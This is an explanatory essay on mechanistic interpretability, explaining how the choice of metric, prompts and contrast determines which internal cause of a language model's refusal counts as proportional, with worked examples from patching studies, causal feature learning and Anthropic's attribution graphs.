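# How the description of a language model's behaviour determines which internal causes explain it

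## What a language model produces and what there is to explain

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Their makers write the training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers inside the network, so anyone who wants to know why a model produced a certain output has to examine the network after training. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that does this. It studies a network's activations, the intermediate numbers computed between input and output, and its typical finding is that a particular part of the network causes a particular behaviour. Most of the field's methods are for identifying the part. Researchers also need to specify the behaviour carefully, because a single output counts as many different behaviours, depending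 on how they describe it.

### From a prompt to a reply

Suppose a user types "Write a threatening letter to my neighbour" and the model replies "I can't help with that". Software first cuts the request into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* gives the example of "camembert", which might become "cam", "emb" and "ert". The markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins are also tokens. Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers.

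Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of similar layers. At every token position there is a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer (leaving out a rescaling step) as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

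where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention part has made its addition but before the MLP has. The attention part consists of several attention heads that run in parallel and move information between positions. A head computes a weight for each token up to the current one and adds in a weighted sum of what those positions hold, which is how the word "threatening" can have an effect at the very end of the prompt. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Because layers only ever add, the final vector equals the starting vector plus everything that the heads and MLPs have written to it, and researchers can work out how much each of them contributed.

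To get the next token, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by a matrix that yields one number for each token in its vocabulary. That number is the token's logit. The softmax formula turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, so only the gaps between logits matter. If the logit of "I" is 2 higher than the logit of "Sure", then "I" is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable as "Sure", whatever the other tokens score. This gap is the logit difference between the two tokens. The probability of "I" on its own is a messier quantity, since it depends on every other logit too.

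A program now draws one token at random according to these probabilities (or, on some settings, always takes the most probable one), appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply. The reply "I can't help with that" therefore takes several runs, each involving some chance. The model determines only the probabilities, so an internal cause of "I" is, strictly, a cause of the probability that "I" had.

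### Looking inside and intervening

Neurons, the single numbers that make up an activation vector, are the obvious internal variables, but they are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers have therefore turned to directions. A direction is a line in activation space, and the variable's value is how far an activation lies along that line. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns many directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Each learned direction is called a sparse autoencoder feature.

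Another tool is the probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains to detect a property from the activations, such as whether the request is harmful. A probe alone does not show a cause, because information can be present in an activation without any later layer using it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond, where a sensitive enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples even though the pond does not use it.

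On the interventionist view of causation, which Millière and Buckner apply to neural networks, X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y, while everything else stays fixed. Anyone with access to a network's activations can run experiments of this kind, which take three main forms.

Patching replaces an activation with one from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one saved activation copied in. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the patched component carries something about the landmark. For a set of components $S$ and a prompt $x$, the size of the effect is

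$$s(S,x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x;\, S \leftarrow \tilde h)\big)$$

where $f$ is the model, $\tilde h$ is the activation from the other run and $M$ is some score that the researcher computes from the output. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, call the same quantity an indirect effect.

Copying from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the component is necessary. If a behaviour needs both of two components, restoring only one won't bring it back, but breaking either one will remove it. If either component is enough on its own, the behaviour survives when only one is broken.

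Ablation removes an activation, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts. It is less precise than patching because an activation in the Colosseum run also encodes that the text is English and that it states a location, and ablation can disrupt all of this information at once. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream. The direction is often the average activation on prompts that produce a behaviour minus the average on prompts that do not. Successful steering shows that the direction can influence the behaviour, but not that the model ordinarily produces the behaviour that way, since, as Barez and colleagues warn, the added vector may work through other pathways.

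A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that a researcher claims produces a given behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by its faithfulness, which is the score $M$ with everything outside the circuit disabled, divided by the full model's score. Circuits can be very small. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) tested an algorithm that finds circuits automatically. They ran it on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, with prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where a sensible completion is any number above 17. The algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. According to Barez and colleagues, however, small circuits usually capture only 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour.

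### One reply, several explananda

The score $M$ represents the behaviour in both the formula for patching and the test of a circuit. Researchers have to specify the behaviour before they can compute $M$.

A scientific explanation typically answers the question "Why did the phenomenon occur?", as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, put it. Philosophers call the phenomenon in such a question the explanandum, the thing to be explained. The reply about the threatening letter looks like one phenomenon, but a person asking why it happened might want to know any of the following:

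- why the logit of "I" was as high as it was at the start of the reply;
- why the reply began with "I" and not with "Sure";
- why it consisted of exactly the words "I can't help with that", when "I'm not able to write that" would have served;
- why the model refused, in whatever words;
- why it regularly refuses requests of this sort.

Why "I" scored high, why it beat "Sure" and why the model refused can have different answers. A component that raised the logit of every common opening word, including "I" and "Sure" equally, would help explain why "I" scored high but not why it beat "Sure". A component that favoured first-person openings would help "I" beat "Sure", but it would also favour a reply that began "I'd be happy to", so it would hardly explain a refusal. Experiments would have to show whether real models contain such components, but an experiment that measures only the logit of "I"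 could not distinguish either of them from a component that responds to harm.

Researchers sometimes use one explanandum as a proxy for another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in 2024, for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, a mixture that gives off toxic gas. The model refused. They traced the causes back from the first token, "I", because the model had been trained to begin refusals with "I apologize". This proxy is reasonable, but it depends on how this model words its refusals, and it would fail for a model that also begins helpful replies with "I". They also removed key parts of the mechanism they had found and read the resulting completions, which tests the refusal more directly.

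### The three choices that fix an explanandum

Conmy and colleagues described the workflow of earlier circuit studies, which begins with choosing a behaviour, a set of prompts that brings it out and a metric for how strongly the model shows it. *MechRL* (2026), which trains an AI agent to search for circuits, starts with the same step and automates only the search that follows. Studies that use patching also need a second set of prompts, on which the behaviour is absent. A study therefore defines what it is explaining through its choice of metric and both sets of prompts, even if its write-up names the behaviour in a single word.

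The prompts set the range of cases that an explanation covers. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result is evidence only about the prompts in the experiment. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces circuits one prompt at a time, on a task where the model has to supply the right one of two names. It finds that the circuits in GPT-2 depend heavily on the order of the names, while those in Pythia, a family of open models, change with small differences in wording. A circuit for the whole task averages over such differences. A set of prompts can also fail to distinguish between possible causes. Mueller and colleagues ask whether a refusal is caused by a concept of toxicity or by something that tends to accompany toxicity, such as the mention of a demographic group. If every toxic prompt in the set mentions a group and no harmless one does, the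 experiment cannot separate the two.

The choice of score can change which layer looks decisive, even when the model, prompt and interventions stay the same. Heimersheim and Nanda ran a patching experiment on GPT-2 Medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of" and plotted the result layer by layer under several scores. The rank of the correct answer jumps at around layer 15, but its probability jumps at around layer 17, where the logit difference rises only modestly. Someone using rank would therefore look for the decisive step two layers earlier than someone using probability. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most because components add to logits, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. That is a good reason to prefer the logit difference for measuring each component's contribution,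 but a weaker one if the question is whether the model gets the answer right. They accept that accuracy is, in a sense, what matters in that case.

The alternative determines what an explanation can leave out. Patching into the Colosseum prompt from "The Louvre is in" identifies the parts of the model that process the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence identifies the parts that respond to the language. If one prompt is about the Colosseum's city and the other is about its country, the experiment finds the parts that select which fact to recall. The experiment misses any component that works the same way in both runs, however important that component is to the output. Conmy and colleagues found that all the circuit-finding methods they compared were very sensitive to the choice of alternative. The output score can also introduce an alternative, as when it is the logit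 of "I" minus the logit of "Sure".

For the threatening letter, the three choices might look like this:

| Explanandum | Prompts | Score | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "I" | This request | Logit of "I" | A lower logit for "I" |
| "I" over "Sure" | This request | Logit difference | A reply that begins with "Sure" |
| The exact reply | This request | Probability of the whole string | Any other string |
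| The refusal | This request | Probability that the reply refuses, in any words | A reply that complies |
| The habit | Many harmful requests | Share of replies that refuse | Compliance with such requests |

Search results alone cannot show whether the right internal cause changes when these choices change. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), different prompts and search settings can lead to different, equally valid circuits for one task, so a new circuit need not mean a new cause. Two behaviours can also appear to have the same cause because the units of the search are too large to show a difference. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. They found that, at the level of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the circuits shared most of their components, and disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy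 by about as much as disabling another task's circuit. At the level of single neurons, only closely related tasks had overlapping circuits.

We still need a standard for choosing the right cause of what we want to explain. Philosophers of causation have proposed proportionality, the standard that a cause should be specific enough for its effect but no more specific than necessary. We can then ask whether describing the same reply differently changes which variable inside the model meets that standard.

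## How grouping the outputs fixes which causes fit

The philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced the idea of proportionality in 1992, in a debate about minds and brains. When someone in pain winces, the state of their brain is already sufficient for the wince, so the pain can seem to play no part in causing it. In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo replies that the brain state contains more detail than the wince needs. If different neurons had carried the same pain, the person would still have winced, which makes the pain the better candidate for the cause. Proportionality applies wherever one description of a cause is more detailed than another, and the usual example used to explain it involves a pigeon.

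### The pigeon and the scarlet target

*Proportionality* (Woodward, 2021) describes a pigeon, Sophie, trained to peck at red targets and nothing else. When she pecks at a scarlet target, we could say that she pecked because it was red or because it was scarlet. "Red" seems the better answer, because "scarlet" leaves out that she would have pecked at other shades of red too. "Coloured" is too broad, because she would have ignored a green target.

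*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* (Fang and Zhang, 2024) applies Yablo's definitions to this example. The definitions start from screening off. A property C screens off a property C* from an effect E if E would still have occurred had C been present without C*. Redness screens off scarletness from the peck, because Sophie would have pecked at a crimson target, which is red but not scarlet.

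A cause C is *enough* for an effect E if C screens off every more specific property that falls under it. E *requires* C if no more general property screens C off. C is proportional to E if both conditions hold. Yablo puts this informally by saying that "nothing more was needed" than the cause and "nothing less would have done".

The target's redness is both enough for the peck and required for it. Its scarletness is enough but not required, because a red target of another shade would also have drawn a peck. Having a bright colour is not enough, because a bright green target would not have drawn one.

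### From colours to internal states

A language model produces probabilities, so there is often no fact about whether a given reply "would still have occurred". Its activations also vary in far more ways than a property that is simply present or absent. We therefore need a version of proportionality that applies to variables and probabilities. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) worked out essentially that in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, though for a different purpose. They wanted to discover which feature of an image causes some behaviour without first listing candidate features. Their method is called causal feature learning.

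It starts from the most detailed description of the cause. For an image that is the exact pixels, and for a language model it could be the exact activations at one layer. Write $P(E \mid do(x))$ for the probabilities of the effect E when someone sets the state to $x$, as patching does, and does not just wait for $x$ to come about. Two states then belong together exactly when setting either one gives the same probabilities:

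$$x_1 \sim x_2 \iff P(E \mid do(x_1)) = P(E \mid do(x_2))$$

This rule produces a grouping, or partition, of all the states into classes that do not overlap. Each class has a definite effect on E, meaning that every way of bringing the class about gives the same probabilities for E. For example, making the target red has a definite effect on pecking because it does not matter which red the target becomes. Fang and Zhang show that having a definite effect is the natural counterpart of being "enough". A preference for coarser groupings corresponds to "required". The fitting cause of E is thus the coarsest grouping in which every class has a definite effect on E.

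There is exactly one such grouping. If two states give E different probabilities, a class that contains both has no definite effect, so any other grouping with definite effects must subdivide the classes that the rule produces. For Sophie, we could describe the cause as a hue between 0 and 360 degrees. Every red hue produces a peck with probability 1 and every other hue with probability 0, so the rule sorts the hues into red and not red.

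Chalupka and colleagues use a made-up case to show why the rule has to be about setting the state. Two hidden switches determine what an image contains. One adds a vertical bar and also makes the behaviour more likely by a route that bypasses the image. The other adds a horizontal bar, which itself makes the behaviour more likely. Both bars predict the behaviour equally well, but only drawing a horizontal bar on an image affects it. Anyone who grouped images by what they predict would treat the vertical bar as important. A probe on a language model's activations can mislead in the same way. Chalupka and colleagues also prove that, except in rare cases, each group formed by correlation falls within a single causal class, so a researcher can group by correlation first and then run one experiment per group.

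The rule gives the coarsest grouping of the states we choose to compare, so the result depends on that choice. Sophie might also peck if someone tickled her chin. "A red target or a tickled chin" would then be a more general cause than "a red target", with the same effect, but it seems a worse explanation. Rubenstein, in *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, treats this spurious generality as a main challenge for theories of proportionality. One solution he discusses is Yablo's, which trades proportionality off against naturalness, roughly how well a category matches real divisions in the world. Fang and Zhang answer that a cause is proportional relative to a chosen set of possibilities, and that the pigeon story tacitly allows only the colour to change. I find Fang and Zhang's answer easier to apply to a language model, where the set of prompts largely determines which internal states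 occur.

 

A study that compares only harmful requests with harmless ones would not include the states in which the model declines because it cannot open a file.

### Merging outputs can merge causes but never split them

Everything so far takes the effect as given. Suppose that we now describe the same outputs more coarsely, replacing E with a description F that merges some of E's classes. F might be "refuses" where E was the exact first token. The probability of each class $f$ of F is the sum of the probabilities of the E-classes inside it:

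$$P(f \mid do(x)) = \sum_{e \subseteq f} P(e \mid do(x))$$

If $x_1$ and $x_2$ give the same probability to every $e$, these sums are equal, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ are also in the same class for F. Merging outputs can therefore merge classes of internal states but cannot split them.

Which outputs we merge can matter a lot, as this invented example shows. A model can open its reply with "I can't", "Sorry", "Sure" or "Here", and we treat each opening as a single token. The model has four possible internal states. In the last two columns, we add up the openings in two different ways.

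| State | "I can't" | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "Here" | Refuses ("I can't" or "Sorry") | "Sorry" or "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| $x_2$ | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| $x_3$ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| $x_4$ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

If the behaviour to be explained is the exact token, no two rows agree, and the fitting cause has to distinguish all four states. If the behaviour is whether the model refuses or complies, $x_1$ and $x_2$ both give 0.90, while $x_3$ and $x_4$ both give 0.10. The fitting cause is then a variable with two values, $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_3, x_4\}$, because the differences within each pair don't affect the probability of refusal.

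The last column also divides the outputs into two pairs, "Sorry" or "Sure" against "I can't" or "Here". This description is exactly as coarse as refusing or complying, yet the cause that fits it is $\{x_1, x_4\}$ against $\{x_2, x_3\}$, which cuts across the cause of refusal. Moving the model from $x_1$ to $x_4$ lowers its chance of refusing from 0.90 to 0.10 but leaves the chance of "Sorry" or "Sure" at 0.25. Moving it from $x_1$ to $x_2$ triples the chance of "Sorry" or "Sure" but has no effect on refusal. Coarser descriptions of the behaviour therefore do not all lead towards the same high-level cause.

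Asking whether a reply begins with the letter S puts "Sorry" and "Sure" in the same category. That category may look contrived, but someone studying how a model handles spelling could have a reason to use it. The rule for finding the fitting cause works equally well for either question and gives no reason to prefer one of them. The dispute over who sets the grain is about whether anything else gives such a reason.

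The same table shows the risk of using one token as a proxy for refusal. "Sorry" has a probability of 0.20 in $x_1$, 0.70 in $x_2$ and 0.05 in both $x_3$ and $x_4$, so the fitting cause of "Sorry" against everything else has three values, even though the effect has only two. A researcher who patched $x_1$ into a run in state $x_2$ would see the probability of "Sorry" fall by 0.50, with no change in how often the model refuses. Patching $x_3$ into a run in state $x_1$ would lower it by only 0.15, although the model would go from nearly always refusing to nearly always complying. Ranking the two interventions by their effect on "Sorry" therefore puts them in the wrong order for explaining refusal.

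### Why real activations need a tolerance

The invented model has four states and round numbers, but a real activation is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that vary almost continuously. Two different vectors will almost never give exactly the same probabilities for every token, so a strict application of the rule would put nearly every activation in its own class. Grouping by the probability of refusal helps a little, since many different activations could give the same probability, but probabilities of 0.900 and 0.901 would still belong to separate classes.

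Kinney and Watson (2020) make this objection to causal feature learning in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, using smoking as an example. In their illustrative figures, the chance of dying before 50 is 0.026 for Marlboro smokers, 0.024 for smokers of other brands and 0.001 for non-smokers. The strict rule separates the two kinds of smoker because their probabilities differ, although for most purposes we would want to group them together.

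According to *Phenomenological Causality*, everyday causal claims are often about large-scale variables whose effects depend heavily on how someone intervenes on them, so even a weak version of the consistency requirement may fail.

In practice, researchers replace "the same probabilities" with "similar probabilities". Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, estimate the effect of each state and run a clustering algorithm on the estimates. They tested this on a simulated experiment with 10,000 images and 100 neurons. A horizontal bar in the image tended to make half of the neurons fire in a pulse, and a vertical bar tended to make the same neurons fire in a rhythm. The other neurons had a rhythm that came and went regardless of the image. The algorithm recovered the right classes of image and of neural response, and ignored the irrelevant rhythm. This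 result is encouraging, but the simulation contained a few clearly separate classes. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) explicitly assumes a finite number of large-scale states so that clustering can work, an assumption that may not hold for a language model.

Exact equality of outputs guarantees a single best grouping of states, but allowing a tolerance can leave us without one. Suppose three states give refusal probabilities of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58, and we count a difference of up to 0.05 as no difference. The state at 0.54 matches both of the others, but they do not match each other. We can therefore group 0.54 with 0.50 or with 0.58, and neither grouping is coarser than the other.

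Researchers in reinforcement learning, who train agents by reward, have the same problem when they group situations to make a task smaller. Their solutions show how much the result depends on the procedure:

- *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* (2022) repeatedly picks the state with the most neighbours within the tolerance and groups it with those neighbours. This would put all three states together, with 0.54 at the centre, even though the outer two differ by 0.08.
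- One method in *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) adds a state to a group if it is close enough to any one member. A chain of states at 0.50, 0.54, 0.58 and so on up to 0.90 could then end up in one group.
- *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) requires every pair in a group to be within the tolerance. This prevents chains, and it comes with a proven limit on how much reward an agent can lose by relying on the groups, which shrinks to zero with the tolerance. It still allows 0.54 to go either way.

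A poorly chosen tolerance can break the result that merging outputs never splits a cause. Suppose one state gives the four openings probabilities of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, and another gives 0.41, 0.41, 0.09 and 0.09. Each opening's probability differs by 0.04, so with a tolerance of 0.05 per token the two states count as alike. But once we merge the tokens into refusing and complying, the refusal probabilities are 0.90 and 0.82. These differ by 0.08, so the states count as different. Small differences could add up to much more over a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. We can avoid this problem by measuring the distance between two states as the largest gap in probability over any set of outputs, which statisticians call the total variation distance. Merging outputs cannot increase this distance, so states that were close stay close.

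None of this determines how large the tolerance should be. In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, Kinney and Lombrozo compare coarse descriptions to lossy compression, in which we give up some information about the effect in return for a simpler cause. A larger tolerance gives fewer groups and loses more information. Anyone who claims that two internal states are "the same cause" of a behaviour therefore needs to state the tolerance and how the groups were formed.

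### Starting from the cause

Interpretability researchers often work the other way round, starting with a sparse autoencoder feature or a direction they have found and asking what it does. In *Proportionality and the Effect-of-Cause Question*, Eberhardt, Fang and Zhang (2024) ask which description of the effect fits a cause already chosen.

We can't always choose an effect by proportionality, because a cause may not be proportional to any effect. Take a colour variable with the values scarlet, red but not scarlet, and not red. It has definite effects on whether Sophie pecks, but it is too detailed to be proportional to pecking. If her behaviour never depends on the shade of red, the variable is too detailed for every other description of her behaviour as well. Eberhardt and colleagues propose that we choose the most specific description of the output on which the cause has a definite effect.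 A cause with a definite effect on one description also has a definite effect on every coarser one, so we should make the description as fine as we can before definiteness fails. When choosing causes, we do the opposite and make them as coarse as we can while their effects remain definite.

Suppose the chosen cause in the invented model is the variable with values $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_3, x_4\}$. Setting it to $\{x_1, x_2\}$ could give "Sorry" a probability of 0.20 or 0.70, so it has no definite effect on the exact token. Its most specific definite effect is on whether the model refuses or complies. A researcher who had tested only $x_2$ might have labelled this variable "says Sorry", which would be too specific.

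More than one grouping of the outputs can fit the same cause, even when the probabilities must be exactly equal. In an example from Eberhardt and colleagues, one value of the cause covers two underlying states. One state gives the four possible effects, $e_1$ to $e_4$, probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and the other gives them 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. If we merge $e_1$ with $e_2$ and $e_3$ with $e_4$, each pair has a probability of 0.5 in both states, so the cause is definite. The same is true if we merge $e_1$ with $e_3$ and $e_2$ with $e_4$. Neither grouping is finer than the other, and the proposal doesn't favour either, so two researchers could both follow the rule correctly and label the same feature differently.

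The finest definite effect can also be finer than we want. Here is another of their examples, with a column added for the merged effect:

| Cause | $e_1$ | $e_2$ | $e_3$ | $e_4$ | $e_3$ or $e_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $c_2$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| $c_3$ | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Every entry is definite, so the rule would keep all four effects separate. But the cause gives no control over whether $e_3$ or $e_4$ occurs. Under $c_1$ neither happens, and under both $c_2$ and $c_3$ the effect $e_3$ is twice as likely as $e_4$. This is a reason to merge the two. Eberhardt and colleagues suggest an optional further step, which merges $e_i$ and $e_j$ if every change in the cause multiplies their probabilities by the same factor:

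$$\frac{P(e_i \mid do(c))}{P(e_i \mid do(c'))} = \frac{P(e_j \mid do(c))}{P(e_j \mid do(c'))}$$

for all values $c$ and $c'$ of the cause where the denominators are above zero. Moving from $c_3$ to $c_2$ triples both $e_3$ and $e_4$. The rule that Chalupka and colleagues gave in 2016 was narrower and merged two effects only if their probabilities were equal under every intervention, so it would have kept $e_3$ and $e_4$ apart.

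For single tokens, the test is whether the cause ever changes the difference between their logits. If a component only raised the logits of "I" and "Sure" equally, we should describe its effect as making the next token more likely to be either "I" or "Sure".

Merging $e_3$ and $e_4$ also loses no distinctions between values of the cause. Since $e_3$ always takes two thirds of their combined probability, any two values that give the same probabilities after the merge also did so before it. By contrast, merging "I can't" with "Sorry" put $x_1$ and $x_2$ together, which had differed in how often they led to each opening. If we also merged $e_2$ with $e_3$ and $e_4$, leaving only whether $e_1$ occurred, the effect would be fully predictable from the cause. But $c_2$ and $c_3$ would then have identical effects, so the cause would again be too detailed.

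Two outcomes can be worth keeping apart even when the cause does not control which of them occurs. In Kinney and Watson's smoking example, dying before 50 and dying after 90 are equally likely among smokers, and also equally likely among non-smokers. The 2016 rule merges them into one outcome, which Kinney and Watson reject as neither scientifically meaningful nor useful. The newer rule merges them too, because equal probabilities change by the same factor. Kinney and Watson would let the decision-maker's preferences decide which outcomes to keep apart. Labelling a language model's features by control alone could similarly group a harmless output with a dangerous one, if a feature raises the chance of both by the same factor.

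### A condition of truth or a virtue of explanation

If the invented model is in state $x_1$ and refuses, the class $\{x_1, x_2\}$ is the fitting cause. Whether $x_1$ also caused the refusal depends on how strictly proportionality is applied. In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo states proportionality as a condition that something must meet to be a cause at all, so $x_1$ would not be a cause of the refusal. His other writings are less strict. In *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, Rubenstein argues that philosophers are wrong to attribute the strict view to Yablo, and quotes Yablo's 1992 remark that "normally the more proportional candidate is to be preferred".

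The strict view has implausible results. Woodward repeats an objection by Larry Shapiro and Elliott Sober, who imagine a variable X that determines Y, where X = 3 and X = 22 both give Y = 6. If X is 3, it seems absurd to deny that this caused Y to be 6 just because X = 22 would have had the same effect. Eberhardt and colleagues add that, on the strict view, we would have to say the scarlet colour had no effect on Sophie.

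Woodward treats proportionality as a virtue that a true causal claim can have to a greater or lesser degree. The claim that Sophie will peck at any coloured target is false, because it asserts a dependence that does not exist. A claim that mentions only scarlet targets leaves out a dependence that does exist, which makes it less complete but not false. Woodward (2018) defends this view against critics in *Explanatory Autonomy*, and in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, his exchange with Christopher Hitchcock, he ties proportionality to the dependencies relevant to a specified effect. On this view, a finding about a single neuron or a single prompt can be true and still explain refusal poorly.

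Fang and Zhang explain that the more general claim is better because it is more informative. If the difference between red and not red has a definite effect on pecking, then so does the difference between scarlet and cyan, a greenish blue, but the reverse does not follow. A patching experiment with one pair of prompts is like showing Sophie only a scarlet target and a cyan one. It can establish that the difference between two activations matters, but not how wide a class of activations would have had the same effect.

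Rubenstein illustrates a complication in Woodward's later work with a platform that collapses under any weight above 1,000 kg. A variable that records only whether the weight exceeds 1,000 kg predicts every collapse, and so does one that records the exact weight. Woodward once counted the unnecessary detail against the exact weight but has since dropped that requirement, so his theory now permits the coarser variable without requiring it. His defence, as Rubenstein reports it, is that explanations in full physical detail are never available in practice. That defence is weaker for a language model, because anyone who has the model can record every activation. But a complete record of which activations lead to a refusal would not show what those activations have in common, which is usually what an interpretability researcher wants to know.

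## Explaining one token on one prompt

The narrowest effect that interpretability researchers commonly explain is the score, or logit, of one token on one prompt. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for explaining it with an attribution graph, a diagram that shows which features raised or lowered the token's logit and what activated those features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

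### How an attribution graph is built

Because single neurons are hard to interpret, Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to stand in for the MLPs. It predicts the MLPs' outputs from their inputs, using features that are mostly inactive at any one time. A sparse autoencoder also uses such features, but it reconstructs an activation instead of predicting an MLP's output from its input. Each transcoder feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

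Replacing the original model's MLPs with these features gives a rough copy called the replacement model. In tests on a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement model predicted the same most likely next token as the original only 50 per cent of the time, although the tests left out the easiest tokens.

To explain a particular prompt, the researchers correct the copy for that prompt. They run the original model, record the gap between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's version, and add that gap back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns (the weights that the heads give to each token) and the divisors in the rescaling steps at their values from the original run. The corrected copy then produces exactly the original's logits on this prompt, but it may compute them differently, and it may not match the original on other prompts.

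The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors that the researchers added back, and the likeliest next tokens. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, their open-source version of the method, include the ten likeliest tokens by default, or fewer if fewer make up 95 per cent of the probability. An edge from node $s$ to node $t$ has the weight

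$$g_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined strength of all the direct routes from $s$ to $t$, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Freezing makes these routes linear, so the edges into a feature simply add up to its input.

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph does not show what causes them. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, and they could not trace where the refusal came from. Because attention is frozen, the graph also leaves out what causes the attention patterns. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" raised the logit of "Sally", but not why the attention heads attended to that word, which is the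 interesting part. Neuronpedia (2026), a website that hosts interpretability tools, has since added a tool that traces attention as well.

The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the last step is to prune it. The algorithm replaces every edge weight with its absolute value and scales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, then

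$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

adds up the paths of every length between each pair of nodes. Suppose one feature supplies half the input to a second, which supplies 0.4 of the input to the "Austin" logit. That path adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the first feature's influence on "Austin". A node's score is its average influence on the output nodes, weighted by the probabilities of their tokens. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring nodes until they account for about 80 per cent of the total influence, and then prunes the edges in a similar way. Typically about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges remain.

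### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out the state first and then the capital. Many features in the pruned graph had related meanings, so the researchers grouped them by hand into "supernodes" with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital", where "say" marks features that promote particular outputs. In the resulting diagram, "Dallas" activates "Texas", "capital" activates "say a capital", and both routes lead to "say Austin". The researchers also found a shortcut to "Austin" that bypasses "Texas", so the model seems to use both methods at once.

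The graph describes the corrected copy, so they tested the graph's accuracy on the original model. They had finalized their labels and groups before this test. They inhibited one supernode at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "Texas". Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model give completions that were not capitals.

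They also took the "California" features from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, activated them in the Dallas prompt and inhibited the "Texas" features. The model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, though some required activating the new features more strongly.

The changes in the model's answers are the best part of this evidence. Some of the agreement between features is automatic, because the intervention holds the earlier layers at values that already reflect the graph's direct edges. Ameisen and colleagues report that setting features to zero often isn't enough to change an answer, so they use negative values. They suspect that their features only partly capture the mechanism.

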